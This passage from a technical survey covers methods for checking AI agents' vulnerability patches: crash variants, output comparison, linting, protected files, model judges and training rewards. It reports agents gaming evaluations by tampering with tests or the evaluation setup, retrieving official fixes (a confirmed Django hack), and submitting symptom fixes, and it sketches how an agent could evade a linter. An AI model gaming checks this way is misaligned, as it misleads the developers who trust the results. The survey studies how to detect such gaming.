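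Feeding crashing inputs back to the agent can still improve its patches, as the gain on P2Patch's held-out exploits shows, but the developer then needs other inputs to test them. Setting aside half of the variants from one fuzzing run may not be enough. Those variants tend to follow similar paths, so a narrow guard that stops one half may well stop the other. Inputs from another fuzzer, or from people who have not seen the patch, give a more independent test.

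Including an exploit in the prompt can also make the repair narrower. In hutool, a Java library, an archive could make the program write files outside the intended directory. The single attempt was guided by a description of several paths through the code, and its patch blocked 80 percent of the held-out exploits. P2Patch's patcher concentrated on the path used by the first exploit, and its patch blocked only 20 percent.

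Kumushi reuses evidence less directly, because the same kind of fuzzing guided its search for the root cause and later tested its patches. This seems to have given it little advantage, since 23 of its patches failed on the variants, compared with 21 of Codex's.

### When nobody finds a bypass

The attacker found no bypass for the hutool patch either, so P2Patch accepted it. But four-fifths of the held-out exploits still worked, making the patch much worse than the one from a single attempt.

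The C and C++ results are more encouraging. In 27 runs, P2Patch produced an accepted patch and the attacker found no bypass. In 25 of those runs, the patch blocked every held-out exploit that the official fix blocks. The two exceptions were in libming and zziplib, libraries for Flash and ZIP files. But each C or C++ vulnerability had fewer than three of these exploits on average, so some of the 25 patches may have gaps that these exploits didn't expose.

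A low bypass rate can result from strong patches or a weak attacker, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two when one model both writes and attacks the patches. When Iranmanesh and colleagues repeated the trial with GLM 5.2 in both roles, the attacker found bypasses in 47 percent of runs, more than with Haiku, but the final patches were better, blocking 92.1 percent of the exploits that the official fixes block.

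Even a long fuzzing run can miss a poor repair. In the Kumushi trial, 305 patches survived the 12 hours of fuzzing, and human raters judged 57 of them to be symptom fixes. Some of those 57 may still block every attack, since the raters judged whether a patch repaired the cause and did not try to exploit it. For the others, the fuzzer may not have reached a path that still triggers the bug.

Shen and colleagues suggest using symbolic execution, which calculates the inputs needed to follow a chosen path through a program, to generate tests that reach both the agent's edit and the code the developers changed. In the mruby bug described earlier, such a test could run both the faulty condition in the compiler and the agent's guard in the virtual machine. The method requires the developers' fix, so it could improve benchmarks but would not help with a bug the developers haven't fixed yet.

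## Testing whether normal behaviour survives

Two of the wrong patches for the image reader pass every crash variant. One deletes the `memcpy`, and the other stops copying at the end of the buffer. A test must check the pixels the reader returns to catch them. Any opaque image exposes the deleted `memcpy`. The shortened copy damages only transparent images, and a test can catch it only by comparing the row with the 40 bytes it should contain.

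This is how four checks would treat the three wrong patches:

| Check | Rejects width 10 | Deletes the `memcpy` | Stops at the end of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test that reads one opaque 64-pixel row | Passes | Caught | Passes |
| ASan run on opaque images | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Output comparison on opaque images of every width | Caught | Caught | Passes |
| New test that expects 40 bytes from the 42-byte file | Caught | Caught | Caught |

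### Existing tests

A project's existing tests are the easiest way to check normal behaviour, but they rarely cover the case that crashed. If they did, the developers would probably have found the bug without a fuzzer.

Even a large test suite can miss a broken feature. In PVBench, PHP has about 18,700 existing tests and LLVM about 128,700. Yu and colleagues found generated patches for both projects that passed all the existing tests but failed the test the developers had added with their own fix. A suite may also check little about each case, like the old libtiff scripts that checked only the exit code.

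PatchBench requires a patch to pass every unit test that passes with the reference patch. On average, the agents met this requirement on 79.9 percent of the tasks. This result may overstate how much existing tests would help with a new bug, because PatchBench puts old bugs into newer versions of each project, and some test suites may already contain the test that developers wrote for the original fix.

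### Sanitizer runs on benign inputs

A fuzzer can supply many more inputs than a test suite. While Shen and colleagues were fuzzing for crash variants, they also kept the inputs that caused no crash. With *P* for the vulnerable program and *P*ᵣ for the program with the reference patch, the benign set is:

*B* = the inputs that cause no sanitizer error in *P* or in *P*ᵣ.

The most useful of these inputs come from the directed fuzzer, because they run the code that a patch is likely to change. In the image reader, changing the transparency byte of the 42-byte file from 1 to 0 produces an opaque image 10 pixels wide, which fails to load under the patch that rejects width 10.

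The simplest way to use *B* is to run the patched program on every input in *B* and look for sanitizer errors, which catches patches that introduce a new memory error. For example, if the fuzz target drew each row without checking that it had received one, the program patched to reject width 10 would crash on the opaque 10-pixel image.

PatchBench's agents passed this check on 95.7 percent of tasks on average. The check is easy to pass, since by definition the unpatched program causes no sanitizer errors on *B* either. It also can't detect wrong output, so an image reader that returned a blank row for every file would pass.

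### Comparing the state inside the program

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in 2025, looks inside the program while it runs. It first fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes, then compares its variables with those of the program the developers fixed. The two patches may have edited different functions, so the comparison needs a place that both programs reach after the repaired code has run. AutoPatchBench finds it as follows:

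1. Record the call stacks that lead to the functions each patch edited.
2. Find the innermost function that the two sets of stacks have in common.
3. In the function that called it, use a debugger to read the arguments, return values and local variables.
4. Compare these values between the two programs, and repeat for many inputs from the fuzzer.

The correct patch for the image reader edits `new_row`, while the patch that shortens the copy edits `read_row`. Since `read_row` calls `new_row`, the innermost shared function is `read_row`, and the comparison happens in the fuzz target. The fuzz target has only a pointer to the row, so the debugger would have to read the bytes at that address to detect that some were missing.

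Meta tested its simple repair program with several models on 113 of the easier bugs. With each model, the program produced patches that built and stopped the crash for about 60 percent of the bugs, but only 5 to 11 percent had a patch that also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, these two checks lowered the success rate from 61.1 to 5.3 percent.

Security experts then reviewed 44 patches from Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the ten minutes of fuzzing:

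| | Comparison accepted | Comparison rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judged correct | 5 | 0 |
| Experts judged wrong | 7 | 32 |

The comparison caught 82 percent of the wrong patches that the fuzzing had missed. More than half of the patches it accepted were still wrong, mainly because few of the 44 patches were correct to begin with. Current agents write better patches, so a patch that passed the same comparison today would be more likely to be correct.

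Some of the rules that prevent false alarms also weaken the comparison. AutoPatchBench treats two programs as behaving the same if both time out. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs. Because build identifiers had caused false alarms, it also ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time", so it would miss a patch that set a field called `timeout` to the wrong value. For some bugs, the program with the developers' fix never reached the chosen place on the crashing input, so there was nothing to compare.

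### Comparing the program's output

PatchBench ignores intermediate values and compares what the program finally produces. Many fuzz targets throw the result away, as the image reader's does. Shen and colleagues therefore changed the targets to record it. Depending on the program, the record contains decoded values, the contents of files the program wrote or the values a library returned. If out(*P*, *y*) is the record for program *P* and input *y*, a patch *p* passes when:

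out(*P*ₚ, *y*) = out(*P*ᵣ, *y*) for every *y* in *B* with a stable, comparable output.

To find unstable outputs, the researchers ran the reference version three times and dropped any input whose result varied.

Fuzzed inputs are often too malformed to produce informative results. One of RDKit's fuzz targets requires a file in a standard molecule format, and it would have returned the same failure value for every raw fuzzer input. For such programs, the researchers wrote a script that places the fuzzer's bytes inside a minimal valid file, so that the program runs far enough to produce a result worth comparing.

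The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent passed the three checks of normal behaviour. The last column shows how much each agent's solve rate would rise if PatchBench left out the output comparison.

| Agent | Unit tests | Sanitizer run on benign inputs | Output comparison | All three | Rise in solve rate without output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.7% | 98.1% | 80.3% | 70.9% | 8.5 points |
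| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.1% | 97.7% | 78.9% | 68.1% | 6.6 points |
| Atlantis | 80.8% | 99.1% | 78.4% | 66.7% | 9.9 points |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 74.6% | 93.9% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 11.3 points |
| RoboDuck | 68.5% | 81.2% | 60.6% | 51.6% | 4.7 points |
| Average of all eleven | 79.9% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 8.1 points |

A patch can pass all three checks without stopping the crash. RoboDuck passed them on 51.6 percent of the tasks but stopped the original crash on 46.5 percent, so the pass rates on these checks mean little unless the patches also pass the crash replays.

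Across the eleven agents, patches stopped every crash variant on an average of about 66 percent of the tasks, and the three checks then lowered that figure by about 20 percentage points. Of those points, 8.1 came from patches that only output comparison caught, and the rest came from patches that the unit tests or the sanitizer run would have caught without it.

Output comparison does not cover inputs that crashed the vulnerable program, because *B* leaves them out. For those inputs, PatchBench requires only that the patched program cause no sanitizer error, so a patch can pass even if it rejects valid ones. In the image reader, every transparent image with at least one pixel crashes the vulnerable program. *B* therefore contains no such images, and PatchBench would accept the shortened copy unless a unit test caught it.

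### Tests that developers write after a fix

When developers fix a crash, they often turn the reproducer into a permanent test. They run the repaired program on it, check that the result is right and store it as the expected result. Several projects have scripts that automate part of this. These tests cover the inputs that PatchBench's output comparison leaves out, since they record what the program should do with files that used to crash it.

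Yu and colleagues describe three kinds of such tests. Each project in PVBench uses one kind, which gives the following counts:

| What the test checks | Example | Bugs in PVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Output | For a malformed video file, the metadata program Exiv2 must exit with code 253, report that it found no Exif data and print the file's name and size | 110 |
| Intermediate results | In the data-storage library HDF5, a request for the selected part of a dataset must return an error code if an earlier call removed the dataset's dimensions | 27 |
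| Assertions inside a script | In CPython, `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` must raise a `TypeError` | 72 |

Output tests suit programs that read a file and print or write something. For a library, the reproducer may be a short C program that makes a series of calls, and developers add a check after each call. The HDF5 test requires the earlier calls to succeed, so a patch that prevented the crash but made one of those calls fail would not pass.

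For an interpreter, the reproducer is a script in the interpreted language, so it can check its own results. Developers sometimes add cases that the original reproducer lacked. For example, the CPython test also calls `sys.remote_exec(0, 123)`.

Most of these tests still cover only one or a few inputs, which helps explain how patches that removed an assertion or made a buffer far too large could pass them.

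### PHP's `range(9.9, "0")`

The PHP bug described earlier shows what such a test adds. PHP represents types by numbers, with 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. In the crashing call, 9.9 has code 5 and "0" has code 7. The function seems to use 7 to mark a string with a single digit, which could mean either a number or a character. The crash then happens in three steps:

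1. At least one code is 6 or higher, so `range` enters the branch that handles strings.
2. To send mixed pairs back to the numeric code, it checks whether the codes add up to less than 12, which is the sum for two strings. Here 5 + 7 = 12, so the check fails.
3. The function treats 9.9 as a string, tries to read its first character and crashes.

The developers changed one condition:

```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING)            /* before */
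if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)   /* after  */
```

Since 5 is less than 6, the repaired function sends the pair to the numeric code.

The developers' test prints the result of the call and compares it with a stored list of ten numbers. The generated patch only added a type check before the crash site, and with it PHP instead prints an error message that the first argument must be a string.

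The expected result follows from PHP's *Define proper semantics for range() function*, a proposal the project adopted in 2023, under which `range` converts both endpoints to floating-point numbers if either is one. The proposal also made the function raise errors for other odd arguments, such as arrays and infinite numbers. An error is therefore the right response to some unusual calls but not to this one, and neither the crash report nor the 18,700 existing tests showed which kind of call it was.

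PatchBench's output comparison would probably have missed this patch. The added check changes the result only for calls that reach the string branch with a number, and those calls crashed before the patch, so they would not be in *B*.

### When there is no correct patch

Output comparison and post-fix tests both require a correct patch, which does not yet exist for the bugs a deployed agent works on. Developers can therefore use these checks to evaluate the agent on bugs that have already been fixed, but not to approve its patches for new ones.

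Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable version instead. A patch passes if, for every *y* that *P* handles without a sanitizer error:

out(*P*ₚ, *y*) = out(*P*, *y*).

For the image reader, comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one would work as well as PatchBench's comparison. The vulnerable program reads opaque images correctly, so differences in output would reveal both the patch that rejects width 10 and the one that deletes the `memcpy`. Opad, the filter from 2017, also compared patched programs with buggy ones, but it checked only for crashes and memory errors.

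The method assumes that the vulnerable program gives the right result whenever it doesn't crash. CVE-2022-1276, the argument-packing bug in mruby, breaks that assumption because the program can give a wrong answer without crashing if the first argument is an array. The developers' fix corrects that answer, so a comparison with the vulnerable version would count the correction as an unwanted change. The agent's guard leaves the wrong answer unchanged, so it would pass.

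Automatic rejection would therefore have favoured the wrong patch in this case. It would be safer to show a developer the inputs whose output changed and ask whether the change was intended. Shen and colleagues did not measure how many wrong patches the weaker comparison would catch, or how many correct ones it would reject.

An agent could also try to write the post-fix test itself. Yu and colleagues leave this for future work, but they recommend giving repair agents the program's documentation, since many of the rules that patches violated are hard to infer from the code. From PHP's documentation for `range`, an agent could work out that the crashing call should return a list of numbers. But if the agent misunderstands what the program should do, its test may contain the same mistake as its patch. Someone else, or at least another model that has not seen the patch, should decide the expected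 result.

### Correct patches that strict checks reject

A strict check can also reject a good patch. Comparing internal state is the riskiest check because, as Shen and colleagues point out, two programs can behave identically while their intermediate values differ. For example, a correct patch for the image reader could add a `bytes_per_pixel` field to the image structure and use it in both functions. The structure would differ from the developers' version, even though both versions produced the same images.

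AutoPatchBench's comparison accepted all five correct patches in the expert review, but five is too few to show that false rejections are rare. A check that wrongly rejected 45 percent of correct patches would still accept all five about one time in twenty.

The evidence for comparing output is somewhat better. The 18 Codex patches mentioned earlier that failed only this check were all wrong. Shen and colleagues did not report a similar review of the other agents' patches or of patches that failed only the unit tests.

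Post-fix tests can be too strict about details. For a malformed schema, the libxml2 test requires a particular error message about a circular definition. A patch that rejected the schema safely but worded the message differently would fail. When Yu and colleagues classified the patches that failed PVBench's new tests, they had no category for correct patches, so the 42.3 percent error rate may be slightly too high.

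Another benchmark, PatchEval, had to be revised because some of its tests were too strict. It covers vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, and provides an environment for running security and functionality tests on 230 of these vulnerabilities. Some of the security tests came from the projects' own regression tests and were tied too closely to one way of fixing the bug. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the revised version, released in July 2026, whose tests check whether the vulnerability is gone, however the patch fixes it.

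Scores on the revised version are much higher, but better models probably account for much of the rise. In *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best system fixed 53 of the 230 vulnerabilities, or 23.0 percent. On the revised tests, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 193, or 83.9 percent. Measuring the effect of the tests alone would require running the same patches through both versions.

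The revision also made some tests stricter about security. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* warns that the projects' original fixes may therefore fail them. If a benchmark compared a patch's output with that of one of these incomplete fixes, it could reject the patch for correcting something the developers had missed. PatchBench's hand-inspected reference patches reduce this risk.

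## Restricting and inspecting the edit

A check that inspects only the edit needs neither a correct patch for comparing outputs nor fuzzing for finding crash variants. It can reject a patch for what it changes, such as a deleted `free` or a rewritten test, before anyone runs the program. But correct and incorrect patches often look similar.

### Anti-patterns

Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for GenProg's benchmark and looked for features that the wrong ones shared. They found 14. Every wrong patch had at least one, and almost no correct patch had any. For example, 28 percent of GenProg's wrong patches deleted an `if` statement, and 39 percent of SPR's added a condition that could never be true. The researchers condensed the features into seven rules:

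| Forbidden edit | Example of a patch that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Delete a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to an error function | In libtiff, remove the `exit` that follows the message "Not a PPM file" |
| Delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop | In PHP, remove the code that checks whether a call succeeded |
| Delete the only statement in a block | In libtiff, remove the line that sets the failure code |
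| Delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` tests | In libtiff, remove the calculation that decides whether to report an error |
| Delete the update of a loop counter | Remove `x++` from a loop that depends on `x` |
| Insert a `return` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block | In PHP, return just before the call that reports an error |
| Insert a condition that is always true or always false | In the web server lighttpd, add `&& !(1)` to a condition, which disables its branch |

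If a candidate patch breaks a rule, the tool discards it, even if it would pass every test, and keeps searching.

Tan and colleagues tested the rules on 86 bugs in 12 programs. The rules barely changed the number of bugs with a correct patch, which went from 3 to 2 for GenProg and from 12 to 13 for SPR. On the 49 bugs not used to derive the rules, neither tool found a correct patch with or without them. The rules did leave fewer patches to read. On those 49 bugs, they cut SPR's output from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 of the removed patches were wrong. When a tool found the same patch with and without the rules, the rules made the search 1.4 times as fast for GenProg and 1.7 times as fast for SPR.

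Forbidding one wrong patch usually just led to another. In findutils, a set of file-searching programs, a statement read past the end of the argument list. GenProg's original patch deleted the only `return` in an unrelated function. With the rules on, GenProg instead deleted the crashing statement, which no rule forbids. The developers' fix moved an index update so that the statement read the right argument.

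Tan and colleagues still prefer the second wrong patch because it points a developer to the right function, and they present the rules mainly as a way to produce better hints. On the 50 bugs where the rules changed GenProg's result, the number of patches that edited the same line as the developers did rose from 1 to 15.

A Java version had a similar effect. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* (2020) reports that the rules cut the number of passing patches for 14 bugs from 67 to 29 and the average repair time by 22.6 percent. These counts don't show how many of the 38 lost patches were correct.

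The rule against early returns suits crash repair poorly, since a bounds check that returns an error is often the right fix.

### Limiting where the agent may write

A system can also restrict which files a patch may touch. A ban on editing fuzz targets, for example, would have stopped PatchAgent's libavc patch. Tests, build files, sanitizer flags and the saved reproducer need the same protection. A grader can enforce the limits like this:

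1. Take only the diff from the agent's environment.
2. Reject the patch, or drop the changes, if the diff touches a protected file.
3. Apply the rest to a fresh copy of the project.
4. Build it with the grader's own scripts and sanitizer flags.
5. Run the grader's own copies of the reproducer and the tests.

A clean rebuild prevents a patch from passing only because the agent changed an environment variable or replaced a script on its own machine, and it avoids replaying an old binary by mistake. But temporary debugging code left in the source would remain, and a patch with a stray `exit` added to isolate the crash would pass the replay. *ContraFix* handles this by reverting all of its analysis agent's logging code before validating the patch, so the final diff contains only the patching agent's edits.

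The protection has to cover every file that can affect the verdict. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent whose grader overwrites only the test files that the official test patch changes, before running the tests. Attempts to weaken those files therefore had no effect on the score. If the agent weakened some other test, however, the edit would survive and could hide a regression.

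File limits don't stop an agent from finding the answer elsewhere. The main text of *FrogNano* reports no successful hacks, but its appendix presents one run on the web framework Django as a confirmed and effective hack. The code submitted in that run was the same as the official fix except for the wording of a comment. PatchBench disables web search to keep agents from retrieving the developers' fixes.

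Some legitimate repairs need to change a protected file, such as a faulty fuzz target or a build script that has to include a new source file. A person should be able to approve these exceptions.

### What hardening achieved

The best figures on a hardened environment come from *The Verification Horizon*, and they concern general coding tasks. The Qwen team removed later commits from each project's history and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. They then recorded which runs contained a suspicious behaviour and how often those runs passed the tests:

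| Behaviour | Share of runs | Of these, passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Changed the evaluation setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Changed the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fitted the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looked up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs that tampered with the tests or the evaluation setup passed less often than average. Hardening may have removed the benefit of tampering, but agents may also tamper mostly on tasks they cannot solve. The team did not publish the same pass rates for an unprotected environment, so readers cannot tell how much of the pattern is due to hardening. Retrieving the solution still helped runs pass, and the team penalized it during training.

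For crash repair in C and C++, there seem to be no measurements of how many wrong patches such protections stop.

### Caps on the size of a patch

A system may also limit how many files or functions a patch can change. There is some reason to distrust large edits. Some patches passed all of PatchBench's checks but left part of the root cause unfixed, and Shen and colleagues describe them as too invasive.

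But a hard cap may hurt performance. Shen and colleagues partly blame Atlantis's weaker result with newer models on fixed workflows, including the one-function limit on its agent Martian. This is plausible, but nobody has run Atlantis without the cap, and its other agents could still write patches that span several functions.

In the image reader, limiting each patch to one function would exclude the correct repair that adds a `bytes_per_pixel` field and uses it in both functions, but would still allow all three wrong patches, since each edits only `read_row`.

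### Patch linting

A linter is a program that checks source code against a list of rules without running it. Applied to a diff, it could enforce the anti-patterns along with some rules aimed at crash repair. The evidence for these rules is uneven:

| What the rule flags | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| A deleted call, `if` or loop | GenProg and SPR, as part of the seven anti-patterns |
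| A removed assertion | The same |
| An early return, or a condition that never changes | The same |
| A branch that singles out a value from the reported failure | Python tasks, in *FrogNano* |
| A handler that catches every exception and ignores it | The same |
| Skipped tests or changed test settings | The same |
| An attribute that switches off a sanitizer | Only a proposal |
| Edits only to functions on the crash stack | Only a proposal, from Wang and colleagues |

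Tan and colleagues tested their rules together, so it is unclear which ones did the work.

The sanitizer rule is needed because a patch can disable AddressSanitizer in the source, which a clean rebuild does not undo. Clang and GCC accept an attribute, `no_sanitize("address")`, that makes the compiler omit AddressSanitizer's checks from a function, even when the grader builds the program with the right flags. Some low-level code needs this attribute, so a patch that adds it should prompt a review rather than an automatic rejection.

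Simple rules for detecting cheating raise many false alarms. Kim, Shi and colleagues used text patterns to search their agent's edits and commands for signs of cheating, and flagged 21.3 percent of runs. Three language models then reviewed the flagged runs and, by majority vote, confirmed cheating attempts in about 2.5 percent of all runs, or roughly one in nine of those flagged.

Some of the false alarms came from legitimate edits. In one task for SymPy, an algebra library, the official fix removed an error, so the agent was right to rewrite the test that expected it. In tasks for the documentation tool Sphinx, about 200 of 220 diffs contained identical changes to build settings that came from the container, not the agent. The reviewers' instructions also describe a patch that should be flagged because it switched to another method for matrices with five or more rows, and the reported example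 began to fail at exactly five.

### Linting the image-reader patches

The four patches for the image reader could look like this. The fifth line is another correct repair if nothing else calls `new_row`, because `n` already holds the right size.

```c
if (img->width == 10) return NULL;                      /* A: rejects width 10 */
/* line 8 removed */                                    /* B: deletes the memcpy */
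memcpy(row, data, img->width * 3);                      /* C: stops at buffer end */
return malloc(img->width * (img->has_alpha ? 4 : 3));   /* D: correct */
unsigned char *row = malloc(n);                         /* E: correct */
```

| Rule | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (correct) | E (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted call | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Early return | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
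| New constant equal to a header value in the reproducer | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Removed assertion, ignored exception or disabled sanitizer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The linter flags two of the three wrong patches. It misses the shortened copy, which looks much like a correct patch because both change one size calculation. To tell them apart, a reader has to know that a transparent pixel takes 4 bytes. The linter also wrongly flags patch E, which replaces the call to `new_row` with a direct call to `malloc`.

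The rule about constants works here only because it compares a patch's constants with the two header bytes, 10 and 1. Patch D adds the constant 4. If the rule searched the whole file and the 40 pixel bytes were random, the chance that at least one was a 4 would be 1 − (255/256)⁴⁰ ≈ 14 percent. With 1,000 random bytes, it would be 98 percent, so the rule would flag almost any small constant.

The rules are also easy to get around. An agent that received the linter's output could replace `width == 10` with `width > 9 && width < 11`, which behaves identically and contains neither header value. An ordinary compiler warning might be more useful against patches B and C, since both leave the variable `n` unused, but an agent could silence that warning by deleting line 6.

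### Model judges

A language model can check things the linter can't, such as whether 3 bytes per pixel makes sense for a transparent image. Three AIxCC finalists used a model to review patches before submission. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, Atlantis's judge checked whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned repair strategy, and the judges in Artiphishell and FuzzingBrain checked for patches that were superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects.

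The competition results don't show how much the judges helped. Atlantis's error rate was only slightly lower than Buttercup's, and Buttercup had no judge. Artiphishell used fuzzing as well as a judge to check its patches, so the judge's effect can't be separated from that of the fuzzing.

To discourage overconfidence, *FrogNano* tells its judge models that most flagged runs are innocent, requires a quotation for every finding, and asks them to answer "unclear" rather than guess. The three models agreed on 93 percent of their verdicts, but similar models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate. The judges could also see the official fix, which doesn't exist for a new bug.

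Choosing among several patches is easier for a judge than approving or rejecting a single one, but how much this improves results varies. Team Atlanta's comparing agent, described earlier, usually beat the best single agent. Kim, Shi and colleagues trained a model to rank patches and had it compare three patches per task, two at a time. Its choices solved 62.8 percent of a set of Python tasks, while random choices solved 61.5 percent. A later version of their agent solved 72.3 percent in at least one of three attempts, so a better judge would have had considerable room to improve the result.

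### Learned overfitting detectors

Researchers have also built detectors that predict whether a passing patch is correct. Some look for suspicious code, some run extra tests and some learn from labelled patches. Their developers often tested them on collections with an artificial balance of correct and incorrect patches.

In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on the mix of correct and incorrect patches that repair tools actually produce. One collection had 819 patches from ten traditional Java repair tools, 129 of them correct. The other had 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a tool based on a language model, 63 of them correct. One detector crashed so often that the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

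They asked how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one. For a detector, they counted every wrong patch it let through, plus one. For a developer choosing at random among *N* patches, of which *K* are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch in *n* picks is:

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One bug in a mathematics library had ten patches, four of them correct. Five random picks include a correct patch with probability 1 − 6/252, or about 98 percent. With four picks the probability is below 95 percent, so the random baseline for this bug is five. The detector LLM4PatchCorrect needed three and Invalidator needed six. A classifier trained on labelled patches rejected all four correct patches.

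The table gives results for the patches from traditional tools. The last column covers the 45 bugs that had at least one correct patch.

| Detector | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected | Bugs where random choice did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect, a language model | 45% | 87% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on labelled patches | 27% | 71% | 84% |
| Tool that measures how natural the code looks | 54% | 49% | 71% |
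| Invalidator, which runs the program | 92% | 35% | 82% |

For FIXCHECK, which also runs the program, random choice did as well or better on 96 percent of the bugs.

Random choice is hard to beat partly because many bugs had only a few patches. The comparison also slightly understates the detectors' usefulness, since it assumes the developer reads every wrong patch the detectors miss before reaching a correct one.

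A repair agent usually submits one patch, so it matters more whether a detector's approval makes that patch more likely to be correct. Of the RepairLLaMA patches, 37 percent were correct, compared with 49 percent of those that LLM4PatchCorrect approved. But LLM4PatchCorrect also rejected 63 percent of the correct patches. On a correlation score that accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, no detector did significantly better than chance on these patches.

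The trial covered ordinary Java bugs, and LLM4PatchCorrect runs on a model with only 7 billion parameters, so a current frontier model might judge memory-safety patches much better. Williams and colleagues suggest combining methods, since the detectors that run the program keep most correct patches and the learned ones reject most wrong patches. Running the program takes longer. Invalidator needed about three minutes for each patch from the traditional tools, while LLM4PatchCorrect needed eight seconds.

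## Using crash replay as a training reward

The checks described so far filter patches that a model has already written. Developers can also use a check to train the model to write patches that pass. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts each task several times, software scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Crash replay looks well suited to this because it produces a clear pass or fail result without a human judge, but if the oracle accepts patches that fix only the symptom, training rewards those patches too.

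### The group-relative advantage

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. If attempt *k* earns the reward *R*ₖ, its advantage is:

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for an agent that reads files and runs commands. Every token the model wrote during an attempt gets the same advantage, while tool output gets none. Training therefore reinforces a useful lookup and a pointless one equally if they occur in the same attempt.

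The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises the average of:

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

The clip function keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Once a token in a good attempt has become 1 + ε times as likely, raising its probability further does not increase the training objective.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the image-reader bug. Two are correct patches, three still crash, and three are the symptom fixes from earlier: one rejects width 10, one deletes the `memcpy`, and one stops copying at the end of the buffer. The basic oracle gives a reward of 1 to the five patches that don't crash, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each of the five gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +0.77. The table compares this with two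 stricter oracles.

| Oracle | Two correct patches | Rejects width 10 | Deletes the `memcpy` | Stops at the end of the buffer | Three that still crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Basic, plus crash variants | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rejects every symptom fix | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With the basic oracle, a symptom fix gets the same advantage as a correct patch. Crash variants catch the patch that rejects width 10, but the advantage of the other two symptom fixes rises to +1.00 because fewer attempts in the group now pass. The stricter oracle is still better because correct patches make up half of the rewarded attempts instead of two-fifths.

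If all eight attempts get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This matters most for bugs that the model cannot repair. In PVBench, 59 of the 209 bugs had accepted patches but none that passed the developers' new tests. For such a bug, the basic oracle would reward only symptom fixes, while a perfect oracle would give every attempt zero and leave the model unchanged.

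### Reinforcement Building

In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues, from the US standards institute NIST and Université Grenoble Alpes, compared weight training with a method that leaves the weights alone. Their method, Reinforcement Building, uses the results of repair attempts to rewrite the agent's scaffold. To pass its training oracle, a patch must meet these conditions:

1. The program builds in a fresh container, and the reproducer no longer triggers a sanitizer error.
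2. Crash variants that fail in the vulnerable program do not fail in the patched one.
3. LeakSanitizer finds no leaks.
4. The project's seed corpus, the sample inputs that its fuzzer starts from, still runs without errors.

The added conditions are meant to avoid rewarding patches that only mask the crash. But the image-reader patches that delete the `memcpy` or shorten the copy would still pass, because none of the conditions checks whether the program's output is correct.

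The training bugs were 153 vulnerabilities from 59 open-source projects. Each round of building has four steps:

1. The target model attempts 24 of the bugs twice each with the current scaffold, and the oracle grades the patches.
2. A stronger agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, reads the full record of every attempt, the oracle's output and the developers' fix. It looks for failures that recur across bugs.
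3. The stronger agent writes two plans, each with up to six edits to the scaffold's instructions, tools, sub-agents, notes or limits. A filter removes edits that name files or functions from the fixes it has read.
4. The current scaffold and both new versions attempt 40 other bugs. The better new version replaces the current one only if it beats it there and again in a fresh set of runs.

The last step rejected the plans in 17 of the 22 rounds for the two Gemma models. The accepted edits mostly corrected problems in how the models worked. Gemma-4-31B's scaffold gained a guard that interrupts repeated commands and a tool for restarting with a note, both meant to break the loops described earlier. A later edit raised success on the 40 bugs by 32.5 percentage points by requiring the model to write its current hypothesis as a comment before each command.

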